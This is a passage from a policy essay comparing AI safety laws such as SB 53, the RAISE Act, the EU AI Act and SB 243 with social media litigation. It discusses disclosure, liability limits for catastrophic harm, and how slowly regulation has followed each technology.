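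SB 53 does more than require disclosure, because a company that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause would satisfy such a rule. The fine is also small compared with what a developer can gain by moving quickly. In the invented example of a developer that loses half its customers by waiting three months, the delay cost $12 billion.

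New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. In July 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Audits make it harder for a company to publish careful rules and then ignore them, but they do less to correct rules that are too weak.

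Legislators in both California and New York first passed stronger versions of these laws. California's SB 1047, passed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to hire outside auditors, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's RAISE Act, as first passed in June 2025, prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the prohibition. The laws the two states enacted require developers to publish safety information but not to withhold a model because of its risks.

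The EU's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, secure them against theft, assess and reduce risks to society, and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, that would be $1.5 billion, enough to matter when deciding a launch date. But the Act leaves a lot of room for argument about how much risk is acceptable, and it sets no common pace for the industry.

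Disclosure can still change incentives indirectly. Incident reports and audits make developers more likely to be caught cutting corners, so they gain less from doing it. These measures work only if somebody acts on what they reveal, and the people most at risk from a dangerous model may not be its customers.

### Laws for companion chatbots

Some states have passed separate laws for companion apps. Since November 2025, New York has required these chatbots to refer users who show signs of suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and to remind all users regularly that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules. It also requires companies to remind users they know to be minors every three hours to take a break, and it lets people harmed by a violation sue.

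An earlier draft of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from offering rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed that clause, which addressed the incentive directly, before the final vote. The law as passed still lets a company train a chatbot on whatever brings users back, but requires the chatbot to remind children every three hours to take a break.

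The design argument applies to chatbots more easily than these laws do. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. The company could not easily say that another user had written the chatbot's words, so it argued that they were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept this argument at that early stage and let claims about defective design go ahead. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so this case will not produce a final ruling either.

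In Europe, a revised Product Liability Directive makes clear that software, including AI systems, is a product, and it covers medically recognised psychological harm. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. Claimants will still have to show a defect and a link to the harm, but courts can order companies to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if a company refuses.

The main measures on both sides differ in legal standing and in whether they touch the incentive.

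| Measure | Standing in early December 2026 | Effect on the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict | Jury finding, under appeal | Makes harm to users cost money |
| Meta's settlement | Binding on Meta | Caps teenagers' use directly |
| EU case on TikTok's feed | Preliminary finding from February 2026 | Could force changes to the design |
| KIDS Act and Digital Fairness Act | Proposals | Would restrict addictive design if adopted |
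| SB 53 | Law | Mostly disclosure |
| RAISE Act | Law, from January 2027 | Mostly disclosure |
| SB 315 | Law, from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Disclosure and outside checks |
| EU AI Act | Law | Requires developers to reduce risks, with large fines |
| SB 243 | Law | Warnings and safety measures, with a right to sue |

### What a lawsuit can and cannot deter

Lawsuits work well for the kind of harm Kaley suffered. She could name the companies, describe her injury and show a jury her doctors' records, and the companies could easily pay what she won. Because thousands of similar claims are waiting, a company can estimate what a harmful design will cost and compare that with what the design earns.

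Liability gives a developer less incentive to prevent a disaster when the damage would exceed what the developer could pay. In an invented example, a developer worth $1 trillion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that would do $20 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $20 billion a year, so society would gain from a precaution that removed the danger for $5 billion a year. But the developer can pay at most $1 trillion, so its expected liability is only $1 billion a year, and a manager who considered only liability would refuse to spend the $5 billion. If the same developer's chatbot instead injured 1,000 users a year at a cost of $2 million each, the developer would owe the full $2 billion and would gain from any fix that cost less.

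Courts also act slowly, and after the harm is done. Kaley started using YouTube at six and won her case at 20. The delay was bad for her, but she could still receive compensation, which would be impossible for people harmed by an AI if it had destroyed the courts.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy in 2024. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could plausibly have been a catastrophe, he would let juries add punitive damages for the risk the developer imposed on everyone else. Courts could then penalise the developer while it still exists to pay. He would also require developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check their precautions. However, juries would have to estimate the probability of catastrophe, which experts cannot agree on. The proposal would also deter nothing if the first serious accident were the catastrophe. For such dangers,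 inspection before release is more likely to work than a lawsuit afterwards.

### How late the law was

People often say that the law came too late for social media and so must come early for AI. The length of the delay depends on when one starts counting. This section counts from the "warning", meaning the event that first made a danger widely known. The warnings used here are the 2021 press reports on Facebook's internal research, the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training, and Garcia's 2024 lawsuit.

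| Product and rule | Product appeared | Rule took effect | Delay from product | Delay from warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, EU Digital Services Act | 2004 | August 2023 | 19 years | 2 years |
| Facebook, settlement with US states | 2004 | August 2026 | 22 years | 5 years |
| ChatGPT, EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | November 2022 | August 2025 | Under 3 years | Under 2½ years |
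| ChatGPT, California's SB 53 | November 2022 | January 2026 | 3 years | Under 3 years |
| Replika, New York's companion law | 2017 | November 2025 | 8 years | 1 year |

The law has been several times faster with AI than with social media, measured from the products' release. Measured from the warnings in the table, however, the EU took about two years in both cases. That result depends on the warning chosen, since starting from Tristan Harris's television interviews in 2017 would give six years for social media. The Commission had also proposed both laws before the warnings in the table. Still, much of the delay over social media passed before the public had seen what the companies knew. This supports disclosure rules for AI, although such rules do little by themselves to change an incentive.

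Congress passed Section 230 with internet forums in mind, eight years before Facebook existed, and the law later protected feeds that nobody had foreseen. The negligence and consumer protection laws behind the 2026 cases are far older than social media. In the United States, Section 230 did as much to delay the correction as the lack of new laws did. Legislators who write AI rules now could make the same mistake, particularly if they grant immunity or forbid states to act. A useless reporting duty is much easier to repeal than immunity that an industry has come to depend on.

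Opponents of early rules have a stronger argument about speech. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports concern that the states won concessions from Meta that would be unconstitutional if a law or court imposed them. For example, in September 2025 the Ninth Circuit let most of a California law on addictive feeds for minors stand while the case continued, but blocked the part requiring platforms to hide like counts. Meta has now agreed to hide them across most of the country. States can therefore obtain through a settlement what they cannot require by law, without any court deciding whether the government should have that power.

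Even laws that only require disclosure can raise the problem. In 2024 the same court blocked parts of another California law, which made platforms report how they moderated subjects such as hate speech, because it forced them to speak on contested matters. A duty to report that a model helped someone break into a power station seems easier to defend in court, since it concerns an event more than an opinion.

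The concern that regulation protects incumbents applies more to age checks than to SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The strictest duties in those two acts fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a start-up avoids most of the cost. Meta can afford software that estimates a user's age, and it is asking for laws that would make app stores verify everyone's age. A small forum may struggle to pay for age checks. The checks also make it harder for adults to read anonymously, regardless of who pays for them.
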